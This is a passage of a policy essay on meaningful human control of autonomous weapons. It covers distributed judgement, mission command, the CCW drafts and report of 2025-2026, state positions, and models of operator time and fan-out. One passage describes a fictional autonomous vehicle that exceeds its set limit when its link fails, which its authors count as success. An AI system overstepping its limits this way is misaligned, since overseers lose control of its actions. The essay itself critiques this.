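### Judgement spread over the weapon's life

Other scholars think this discussion puts too much weight on the person nearest the weapon. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof, whose research draws on conversations with more than 50 targeting practitioners, describes a routine bombing mission. An F-16 pilot is to attack a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a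 commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

If meaningful control requires the person who releases a weapon to judge the target first-hand, this pilot lacks it, and so do many others whose missions nobody finds objectionable. Ekelhof prefers to ask whether the armed force as an organisation controls the critical decisions. She calls this distributed control, and warns that rules written without knowledge of current practice could weaken existing law.

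The legal scholar Lena Trabucco extended the idea back to the design stage in a three-part study published in 2025, which she summarises in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Developers exercise judgement when they choose training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders exercise it when they train their units, decide whether to deploy the weapon, and set its area, targets and duration. Operators exercise it when they authorise updates or adjustments, watch how the system behaves, and break off an engagement that is going wrong.

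Trabucco thinks operators may have the least control of anyone involved, though the public tends to see them as the last safeguard. They tire and trust the machine too readily, and it may act faster than they can follow. She wants states to use the earlier stages to make up for these weaknesses. Commanders must thoroughly understand the risks of the particular weapon, though they don't need to write code.

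The bus example supports her, because much of what determines whether the bus is hit happens before launch. If the developers trained the recogniser on buses, the munition may ignore this one. If the commander had chosen ten minutes instead of two hours, the munition would never have met the bus. An operator with three seconds to react can't make up for both omissions. On this view, the developers have to know, perhaps years ahead, how often the recogniser mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. The commander has to know that figure and the local traffic before launch. The operator has to know, throughout the two hours, what a bus looks like on the screen and how to stop the attack.

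The comparison with the F-16 is weaker than it looks, because people with time to think had examined the compound, which was not going to move, while nobody had examined the bus. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* to a Dutch proposal that places control at the planning stage. Planners can decide in advance whether to attack targets they know about and can map, but not targets that turn up during the mission. Ekelhof accepts that the pilot's legal role may be very different in such missions. She also reports that these pilots may receive so little information that they don't know what type of target they are attacking. Even if this is normal practice, that does not show that it gives anyone enough control.

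Spreading judgement over many people also makes it easier for each to rely on the others. The developers may assume that the commander will close the road, while the commander assumes that the operator will spot a bus, and the operator assumes that the developers trained the software to recognise buses. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes attaching responsibility to judgements that commanders actually make, at human speed and with adequate information. Trabucco likewise wants states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Otherwise, the term "distributed control" could be applied to an organisation in which nobody had considered whether a bus might be on the road.

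### Command in place of supervision

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) questions whether people should supervise the machine's actions at all. Live supervision needs a communication link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that armies want from autonomous systems. The paper instead proposes giving machines the kind of orders used in mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who proposed instructions for weapons modelled on the advance directives that patients leave for their doctors.

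Navies already exercise some control before an attack. War on the Rocks gives the example of Aegis, an American ship-defence system with four levels of autonomy. A commander can choose a different level for each type of threat, depending on the ship's location, and so does not have to make every decision separately.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above set limits, and it must send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. Hepworth and colleagues count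 this as a success because the vehicle exceeded its limit to fulfil the commander's intent, as a good human subordinate might.

The order to the munition over the road might be to strike armoured vehicles, but to hold fire and report if a civilian vehicle appears. When giving it, the commander would have to know what might appear, whether the munition can recognise it, and what the munition does when it cannot report. After launch, the commander would need to know only what the munition reports.

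The hospital story shows why a machine's behaviour without a link matters. A commander can approve a detour after it has begun, but approving a strike after it has happened is too late. A munition that treated its limits as the vehicle treated its 5% might attack an armoured vehicle beside the bus because the target was important and nobody answered. A weapon's limits would therefore have to apply whether or not the link works, and the weapon would have to hold fire by default. With those changes, the proposal would come close to the strict limits at activation that the ICRC wants.

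Mission command among people also relies on much that orders leave out. A lieutenant sent to stop armoured vehicles on a road knows, without being told, not to fire on a bus full of villagers, and can work out what to do about an ambulance or a wedding party. With a machine, somebody has to think of these cases beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust between commanders and subordinates does not carry over to machines, and would replace it with confidence based on certification, testing and joint training. They think it may be impossible to predict everything the machine will do, so they would have designers shape its choices with constraints and preferences. The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, so the two positions are compatible only if the constraints alone make the effects predictable enough.

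### Rules that vary with the mission, the place and the weapon

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can exercise control in various ways and that workable policy depends on classifying those ways carefully. Amoroso and Tamburrini had already tried to turn such a classification into law with their "if-then" rules, which set a minimum human role for each kind of use. By default, a person chooses every target, independently or from a list of suggestions. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

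| Situation | Minimum human role |
|---|---|
| Default | A person chooses each target |
| Planners have already chosen a known target | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed and approves the strike |
| Crewed vehicles or combatants in a place without civilians, such as the high seas | A person approves each strike |
| Defence of occupied sites or vehicles against incoming shells and rockets | A person supervises and can veto |

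Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the requirement should move back towards the default if a weapon loiters, works in a swarm or uses learned decision-making. They reject attacks with no human role after activation, unless the time and area are so limited that the targeting decisions are clearly still the user's.

Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish between two uses of guided missiles. In one, a person fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, so the person has chosen the targets. In the other, the British Brimstone missile searches a set area and hits what it finds. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not allow it as an exception, because the missile makes the final selection. An early Brimstone that could work only in this way did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force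 asked for a version that let a person mark the target with a laser.

The munition over the road loiters, is used offensively and looks for targets that nobody has yet identified, so under the default rule the commander may not let it strike on its own. A person has to look at each possible target just before the strike and know what it is and who is near it. Even if the commander wrongly claimed the exception for places without civilians, a person would still have to approve each strike and would have a chance to see the bus. The rules therefore give some protection against a bad forecast, whereas an assessment at activation gives none unless someone keeps watching.

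This protection has a military drawback, since an enemy can stop the munition from striking by jamming the link. The rules also depend on how an army describes its mission. An army that said the munition was defending a nearby base might claim that a veto was enough, and an operator would then have to spot the bus unprompted. The rule on loitering counts against such a claim, but Amoroso and Tamburrini leave the exact terms to states.

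Much of the disagreement between these scholars comes from their examples. A judgement made in advance can replace a later one as long as the facts it relies on don't change. A compound will stay where it is overnight, and a shell falling towards a base is unlikely to stop being a valid target. Traffic on a road can change within minutes, so the bus example favours a check just before the strike, if someone can carry it out.

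### Whether working with the system erodes judgement

All these proposals rely on somebody with sound judgement. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London doubts that people will keep that judgement. She argues that a system's screens, recommendations and pace affect what users notice and which choices seem reasonable to them. She therefore rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool that has no effect until its user makes a decision.

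Schwarz describes three limits on what users can do. First, people tend to treat a sophisticated and opaque machine as the expert and themselves as novices. Second, they lack knowledge they would need to object. An operator may know a human commander's prejudices well enough to challenge an order, but cannot see a bias in the training data. Third, a system that predicts and recommends creates a sense of urgency and leaves little time for deliberation. Schwarz fears that people who work this way will gradually lose their skill in making moral decisions about killing.

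After an operator has approved forty correct strikes, automation bias might keep them from noticing when the bus appears beside an armoured vehicle. Schwarz's worry would remain even if they did notice it. By then, the operator may see the passengers as one more number on the display and no longer feel any need to hesitate.

Schwarz grants that training, expertise and long experience might overcome the tendency to defer to the machine. But she notes that these systems need frequent software updates, so users may never form a reliable picture of how they behave. Armed forces can reduce this problem by holding back updates during a deployment and retraining crews after each update. Trabucco counts unit training and the oversight of updates among a commander's tasks. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty that obliges states to train users to keep thinking critically, and note that the protocol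 on blinding laser weapons already requires training. Institutions can also give the hardest judgements to people who have time for them, such as the staff who vetted the compound in Ekelhof's example.

These measures give some reason to think that judgement need not decay, but training cannot give an operator more time. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that training and good design are no "panacea", so they also reserve certain decisions for people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a proposal to speak of "mindful" instead of "meaningful" control, to stress deliberate, conscious judgement. The new term describes what Schwarz fears losing, but adopting it would not make a tired operator more attentive.

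The final step of Schwarz's argument, from known habits of deference to a lasting loss of moral skill, is a prediction, and so is the reply that training and institutions can prevent the loss. Argument can establish what somebody would have to know to keep the bus safe, and by when. Evidence from people at work is needed to show whether a commander can forecast two hours of traffic, and whether a tester's warning about buses will reach that commander. The same kind of evidence is needed to show whether a supervisor who has watched an empty road for seventy minutes will see the bus in time, and whether a person who must approve every strike will really examine each one.

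## What states have agreed to and what they have refused

Governments have tried to specify what a weapon's user must understand, both in their own military rules and in a UN expert group that began work in 2017. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes that this gives every state an effective veto.

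Any government in the group can veto a requirement, so the group's texts contain only requirements that no government, not even the ones that build the most advanced weapons, cared enough to block. A requirement may be missing even though dozens of governments supported it and only one or two firmly opposed it.

### The draft of December 2025

The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, human-machine interaction could happen at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with the law, and should depend on factors such as the operational context. Article 36 (2019) objected that "operational context" could mean the circumstances of one specific use or something as broad as use at sea. A commander can learn from this principle that context matters, but not what to find out about it. The group's 2023 report was more concrete. According to Digital Watch's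 *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), states were to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, and to train operators adequately.

From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, compiled states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). As of 18 December 2025, the group's text contained wording on which it had provisionally reached consensus, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was agreed (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

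Two of its clauses concern what a user must be able to foresee. The first prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. To prevent this, the second calls on states to ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

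The prohibition is the stronger rule, but it doesn't specify who must anticipate the effects. An army could argue that its engineers had anticipated them, even if the commander had not. The other clause names the right people, but it only sets out what states "should" ensure. Together, the two clauses come close to what the ICRC asks of a commander at activation. The commander who releases a loitering munition over a country road for two hours would have to know that the recogniser had passed its tests and also anticipate the bus.

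Other measures in the draft reduce how much the user must foresee. A person should assess the legal obligations, paying particular attention to the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Users should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. States should confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

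The draft covers understanding in a separate part, on the weapon's whole life cycle. Under this part, states should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The means are testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of use in operational environments, and guidance, training and instructions for operators and those in the chain of command. States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". A later part, on responsibility, adds understandable interfaces between people and machines, and training in the limits of the autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, welcomed that paragraph when the group met again in March.

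Of the eight things a user needs to know, the draft covers those about the machine better than those about where it is used. Testing should reveal error rates and the conditions in which the weapon fails, and the clause on mission parameters covers changes after activation. No clause requires anyone to find out what share of the local traffic is military, which civilian objects would match the target profile, or how the enemy might deceive the sensors. Those duties are only implied, because nobody can anticipate the effects of an attack without this information. The draft also does not require a check on whether the training worked, so an army could consider the training clause fulfilled once it had run the course and handed out the manual.

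### The report of September 2026

The draft final report before the group in July 2026 included more requirements for the weapon itself than the December text. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph of the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapon operates. None of those four words appears in the December text. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph, and linked it to the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

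The group began its last meeting on 31 August and adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The final version no longer contained the four requirements. Human Rights Watch reported that it also lacks the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and that it narrows the applicable law from all international law to IHL.

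In the machine-made transcript of the following week's meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presents the report and lists what remains: prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He says the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

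| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgement" |
| Understanding | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through testing and training | The chair lists understanding of use and anticipated effects |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | In the July draft, absent from the report |
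| Restriction to military objects | Included | Missing by July; the ICRC asked for a similar limit |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits on scale | Missing from the chair's text in the final week; several delegations asked for it back |
| Ethical considerations | States should have due regard for them | Cut |
| Design and development | Rules apply to both | References cut |

The report seems to keep the December draft's core requirement for users, that people must be able to understand what the weapon will do in the circumstances at hand. The chair's summary doesn't mention interfaces or automation bias by name. The December draft covered them in its measures on accountability and on the weapon's life cycle, and both groups of measures remain in the report in some form.

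The four deleted words matter to users in different ways. A commander working from test results relies on predictability and reliability, so they belong to functional understanding. Explainability belongs to the more demanding view that users should know why the machine picked an object. Traceability mainly helps investigators reconstruct a strike afterwards, though commanders can also learn from their findings.

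Deleting the first two words shifts the burden from the state to the commander, although they are redundant in the sense that nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. A predictability requirement obliges a state to field weapons that are predictable enough. Without it, the commander has to judge whether the weapon meets that standard, perhaps with little test data. The cuts to design and development have the same effect. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these weapons. They called for stronger technical standards and continuous legal review of materially modified systems.

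The report's description of an autonomous weapon also affects what a user has to understand. Paragraph 25, quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts referred to integrated components. Sari observes that a network might use one sensor to find a target and another to confirm it, and might swap them as conditions change, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. A commander who has learned the limits of one sensor may then find that a different one supplied the target.

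In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair also explains the phrase "specific group of targets". It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a formation they have identified. If they have specified only a class of target and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a similar distinction between a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks and a missile that searches an area for tanks.

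### Why the order of three words mattered

Delegations spent much of the final week on the paragraphs around the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The dispute over word order was partly about whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people may sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand. The chair had asked states this question in 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists it among his questions for an informal consultation.

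Israel supported the new order. Its delegate argued that the old phrase, taken as a single concept, was easy to read as meaning ongoing human control over the system's operation (automatic transcript of the debate, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). In Israel's view, people could exercise judgement through design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. Britain gave a different reason, saying that states control their forces and weapons in many ways, of which direct human mechanisms are only one, and that human judgement has to determine how those controls apply.

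Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Singapore also wanted to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because the legal test is what attackers could expect, not perfect prediction.

The air-defence example shows that constant intervention is impossible for some weapons, but it may still be needed for others. A munition that circles for two hours, for instance, leaves far more time to intervene. The example also does not change what users should know before activating a weapon, because an air-defence crew can study the system's error rates long before a missile arrives.

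The ICRC took a middle position. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in a specific attack. This makes the user's knowledge more important, because a commander with no live link to the weapon could still have control if the limits are tight and the commander knows the place well.

Bangladesh feared that "indirect" control would become merely remote or procedural. It wanted human judgement to stay meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which the weapon applies force. In the country road example, Israel's reading might require only that the commander choose the area and the two hours with care. Bangladesh's reading would also seem to require somebody to take account of the bus. The phrase "control and human judgement" could support either reading.

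States also disagreed about whether the practical limits were optional. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" and "inter alia" risked turning safeguards into suggestions. The ICRC responded to calls for looser wording by noting that the measures already required little, since they set no maximum area or period. Canada, by contrast, said the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations.

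### The reasons of those who resisted

The United States has long accepted that people must exercise judgement over the use of force, but it rejects "control" as the standard. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out the American reasons in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

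This wording changes what a user has to achieve. Good faith and care describe how a person decides, while control also depends on what the person can foresee and bring about. Suppose an officer reads every document the manufacturer supplied, asks sensible questions and launches the weapon in good faith, but nobody has tested its recogniser on refrigerated lorries. The officer has arguably taken care too, yet cannot foresee how the weapon will respond when such a lorry drives past. A strict standard of care might require the officer to ask about lorries first, though the phrase itself leaves this open.

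Mako and Al-Thani identify three recurring American arguments. The first is that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards could put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. The third is that people remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the parameters, operators monitor the weapon and lawyers review it before it enters service. The United States adds that the right amount of judgement varies. A defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city.

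The last point is reasonable, and Amoroso and Tamburrini base their rules on the same observation. But they want states to agree on a minimum for each kind of use, whereas the United States would leave the choice to each armed force. The argument about military disadvantage is stronger against mandatory live supervision than against a duty to understand the weapon and where it will be used, because learning in training that a sensor fails in fog does not slow a commander down in combat.

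Russia told the preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that these weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm. Russia accepts the word "control", which the United States refuses. It called human control an important element in obeying the law, but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. China also welcomed the report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate for further work.

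Türkiye joined the consensus but read out a list of reservations before the report's adoption. It said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It reads the word "must" in the text as restating the obligations each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the detailed rules on precautions and on legal reviews of new weapons. It also said that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

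That last reservation could limit what users learn. An army that buys a weapon abroad may need to know which images the maker used to train the recogniser, because they help show where the test results stop applying. A summary from the maker might be enough for a commander and would not expose the data. Without the data or a summary, the buyer has to repeat much of the testing.

### Those who wanted more, and the decision of November 2026

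The ICRC thought the July draft good enough to start negotiations but too weak to become a treaty as it stood. It wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the people they target, or whose target profile represents a person. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Users would then not have to track which civilian buses soldiers were using, but they would still have to know which buses the sensor might mistake for a tank.

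Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria and Human Rights Watch nevertheless regarded the report as a basis for negotiating binding rules. By then 76 states supported such negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

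A majority could not decide the matter. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that states at the review conference agreed on 21 November to take two years to suggest regulations, which may be legally binding or optional. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. States have therefore not settled whether a user's knowledge will become a legal requirement in addition to existing IHL.

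### The American directive

The United States resists international standards on control but has detailed rules of its own. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Mako and Al-Thani still treated the 2023 version as governing policy in May 2026. That version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

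Some of its requirements are more specific than those of the UN draft. The interface must be easy for properly trained operators to understand, and must give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training and doctrine must enable operators and commanders to understand how the autonomous functions work, and what those functions can and cannot do, in realistic operational conditions. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt for further input.

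The directive also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic tests against an adaptive enemy who takes countermeasures. The testing requirement covers deception, which the December draft leaves out. For the munition over the country road, testers would have to find out what happens when the enemy places a heated decoy next to a bus stop, and trainers would have to teach users the result.

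The directive makes it harder to argue that such requirements are impractical, since the country with the largest military budget has imposed them on itself. But "appropriate" has no fixed minimum, and the Pentagon can revise the directive without consulting other countries. Mako and Al-Thani themselves warn that the flexible standard may become "more formal than substantive" in future wars, and to prevent this they recommend minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions.

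### Agreement on words

Türkiye and Austria joined the same consensus in September, Türkiye on the understanding that the report added nothing to existing law and should not lead to a treaty, and Austria in the hope of negotiating one from it. The Lieber Institute post *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons* argues that the report does little more than repeat existing international humanitarian law. Even if that is right, the agreement makes it awkward for any government that joined it to claim that a user need not understand a weapon's effects.

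The texts don't show whether governments act on them. The UN documents set no number of training hours, no pass mark for operators and no maximum rate of false alarms, so outsiders can't use them to tell a well-prepared unit from a badly prepared one. Armies also keep most test results and training records secret. A government can endorse every clause about what users must understand and still send a commander into a district where one vehicle in fifty is military, with no information except a test report that puts the system's accuracy at 95%.

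## How much interaction time, workload and communications allow

The UN draft of December 2025 calls for users to be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, but it doesn't specify how much time they need. Engineers who study remotely operated machines have models that quantify such requirements in seconds, machines per operator and staff per shift. These models can show that a person had no chance to judge, but showing that a person judges well takes experiments on people.

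### The time budget

In the simplest model, the time a person has is the distance to an approaching object divided by its closing speed (the rate at which the gap shrinks), minus the time the machines need. What remains must be long enough for the person to perceive the object, understand what it is, decide and act.

time for the person = distance / closing speed − machine processing

If a ship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, the missile arrives after 100 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or after 33 seconds at 900 metres per second. If the radar, the computer and the launcher together use 10 of those seconds, the crew has 90 seconds to respond to the slower missile and 23 to respond to the faster one. An operator who takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to identify the object, 5 to decide and 2 to give the order needs 25 seconds, which leaves ample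 time against the slower missile but is 2 seconds too long against the faster one.

People can work on only one complex problem at a time, so an operator must deal with missiles that arrive together one after another. The same operator could deal with three slow missiles in 75 seconds, but would finish with a fourth after 100 seconds, ten seconds too late. In practice, operators can have even less time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, report that American Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution.

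In defence, the time available for a decision depends mostly on the enemy, since a ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile, while in attack it depends mostly on the weapon's designers and users. Suppose the loitering munition over the country road hits its target 20 seconds after selecting it, can be aborted until 3 seconds before impact, and sends its video with a 2-second delay. The operator then has 15 seconds to spot the bus and abort the attack, and someone who needs 25 will be too late. The designers could allow more time by having the munition circle for another minute after alerting the operator.

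In their scoring rules for cyber weapons, Nayak and colleagues usefully define the interval as the time between an action becoming visible to its user and becoming irreversible. They give a score of 0 when the two moments coincide and 1 when hours separate them. For the munition, the interval ends at the last moment when an abort still works, which comes before impact.

### From one machine to several

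A supervisor with several machines has to divide their time among them. The usual measure is fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich defined in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

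fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can operate unattended for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 5, because the operator can attend to four other drones in the meantime.

This holds only if each drone needs help just as the operator becomes free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed anything is wrong.

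fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 1 minute of waiting, the same operator can handle 4 / 2 + 1 = 3 drones. Cummings and Mitchell offer this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a given person will manage.

### Busy machines and well-judged attacks

Both formulas count the machines an operator keeps busy, but they don't measure how well the operator judges attacks. A robot counts as long as its performance stays above a chosen threshold. For an assault, Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring performance by targets destroyed and losses taken, so a drone that also hit a civilian lorry would score no worse.

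Careless supervision raises fan-out. If an operator approves each strike in 5 seconds instead of a minute, fan-out rises from 5 to 49. Too much trust has a similar effect. Olsen and Goodrich observe that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time. By the same reasoning, users with automation bias leave robots alone for longer and so seem able to handle more of them.

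A high fan-out is therefore not evidence of control, though a low one is evidence against it. An operator who cannot keep eight drones on course should not be expected to judge eight attacks well. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argued that a set of measures should cover the most important aspects of a system's performance. For a weapon, the measures would have to include strikes on the wrong object.

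Designers can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. Olsen and Goodrich consider this a poor tradeoff when the aim is to reach a destination quickly, but possibly a very good one when the aim is to study the rocks and trees on the way. Checking who is near a target is more like the second task, because it also requires observing the surroundings.

### Simulated missiles and drones

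Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences, in two half-hour sessions with 7 or 13 events that required a change of plan. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

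Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to solve a drone's problem once they turned to it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator finished with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. These figures can't be applied directly to the ship's time budget, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time and the task was to replan a mission. But they suggest that the assumed 25 seconds may be optimistic. An operator who took 81.5 seconds would use nearly all of the slow missile's 90 seconds, and adding the average 35-second wait would exceed that limit.

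In the busier session, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for attention reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The smallest reduction, 36%, was at the highest level, so firing the weapons automatically did not eliminate the problem. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone was in trouble. At another level, the computer suggested ways to spread out busy periods, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people were tested at each level, so the ranking of the levels is uncertain.

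Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the largest numbers of machines that operators had handled effectively in earlier simulations. The numbers ranged from 1 to 12 and clustered at 4 or 5 when a person had to approve the computer's proposals and had some help with navigation. Operators handled 8 or more only when the machines did much more by themselves. The highest number, 12, was for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew and navigated without help and needed people only to choose new targets. When US Navy personnel tried to supervise 16 of these missiles in a simulator, their performance and situational awareness fell markedly.

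In most of these studies, experts watched the operators and judged whether their performance was acceptable, so "effectively" has no consistent definition across the studies. In one model that penalized fuel use, delays and missed targets, the best number of drones was two to four.

The clearest evidence that output does not always track awareness comes from an experiment on building inspection. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of a city centre. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute sessions, which the researchers paused three times each to ask what was going on.

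| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

When the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones, each drone did almost as much work as before, but the pilots' knowledge of which drones had stopped, why, and which might stop next fell by about a quarter. Measuring output alone would have missed this. With 15 drones, several pilots gave up planning and reacted to alerts. One said five would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it and "15 I only do in a simulator". There were only six pilots, and satellite navigation failed more often in the larger fleets, so size was not the only difference. On an armed mission, pilots would also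 need to know what each drone was about to hit.

### Swarms

In a swarm, robots coordinate with one another and the operator directs the group. The largest tests were held at US Army urban training sites under OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can. Their team had designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, and brought 183 to the final exercise, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023).

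Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compares the commander, who did not drive the vehicles, to an American football quarterback who picks a prepared play and makes small adjustments. Every ten minutes, commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue, and in the final exercise they also wore sensors. The estimated workload often passed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time (Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*), and the commander completed the missions.

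Completing a mission in an exercise doesn't show that the commander could have judged a hundred attacks. A few minutes of overload may be harmless when robots are searching a building. But armed robots would probably carry out the most strikes during those minutes, because that is when the commander has the most decisions to make at once.

"One person" also needs qualifying. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, lists a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who monitors the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission and followed it in the software but did not give the robots direct orders.

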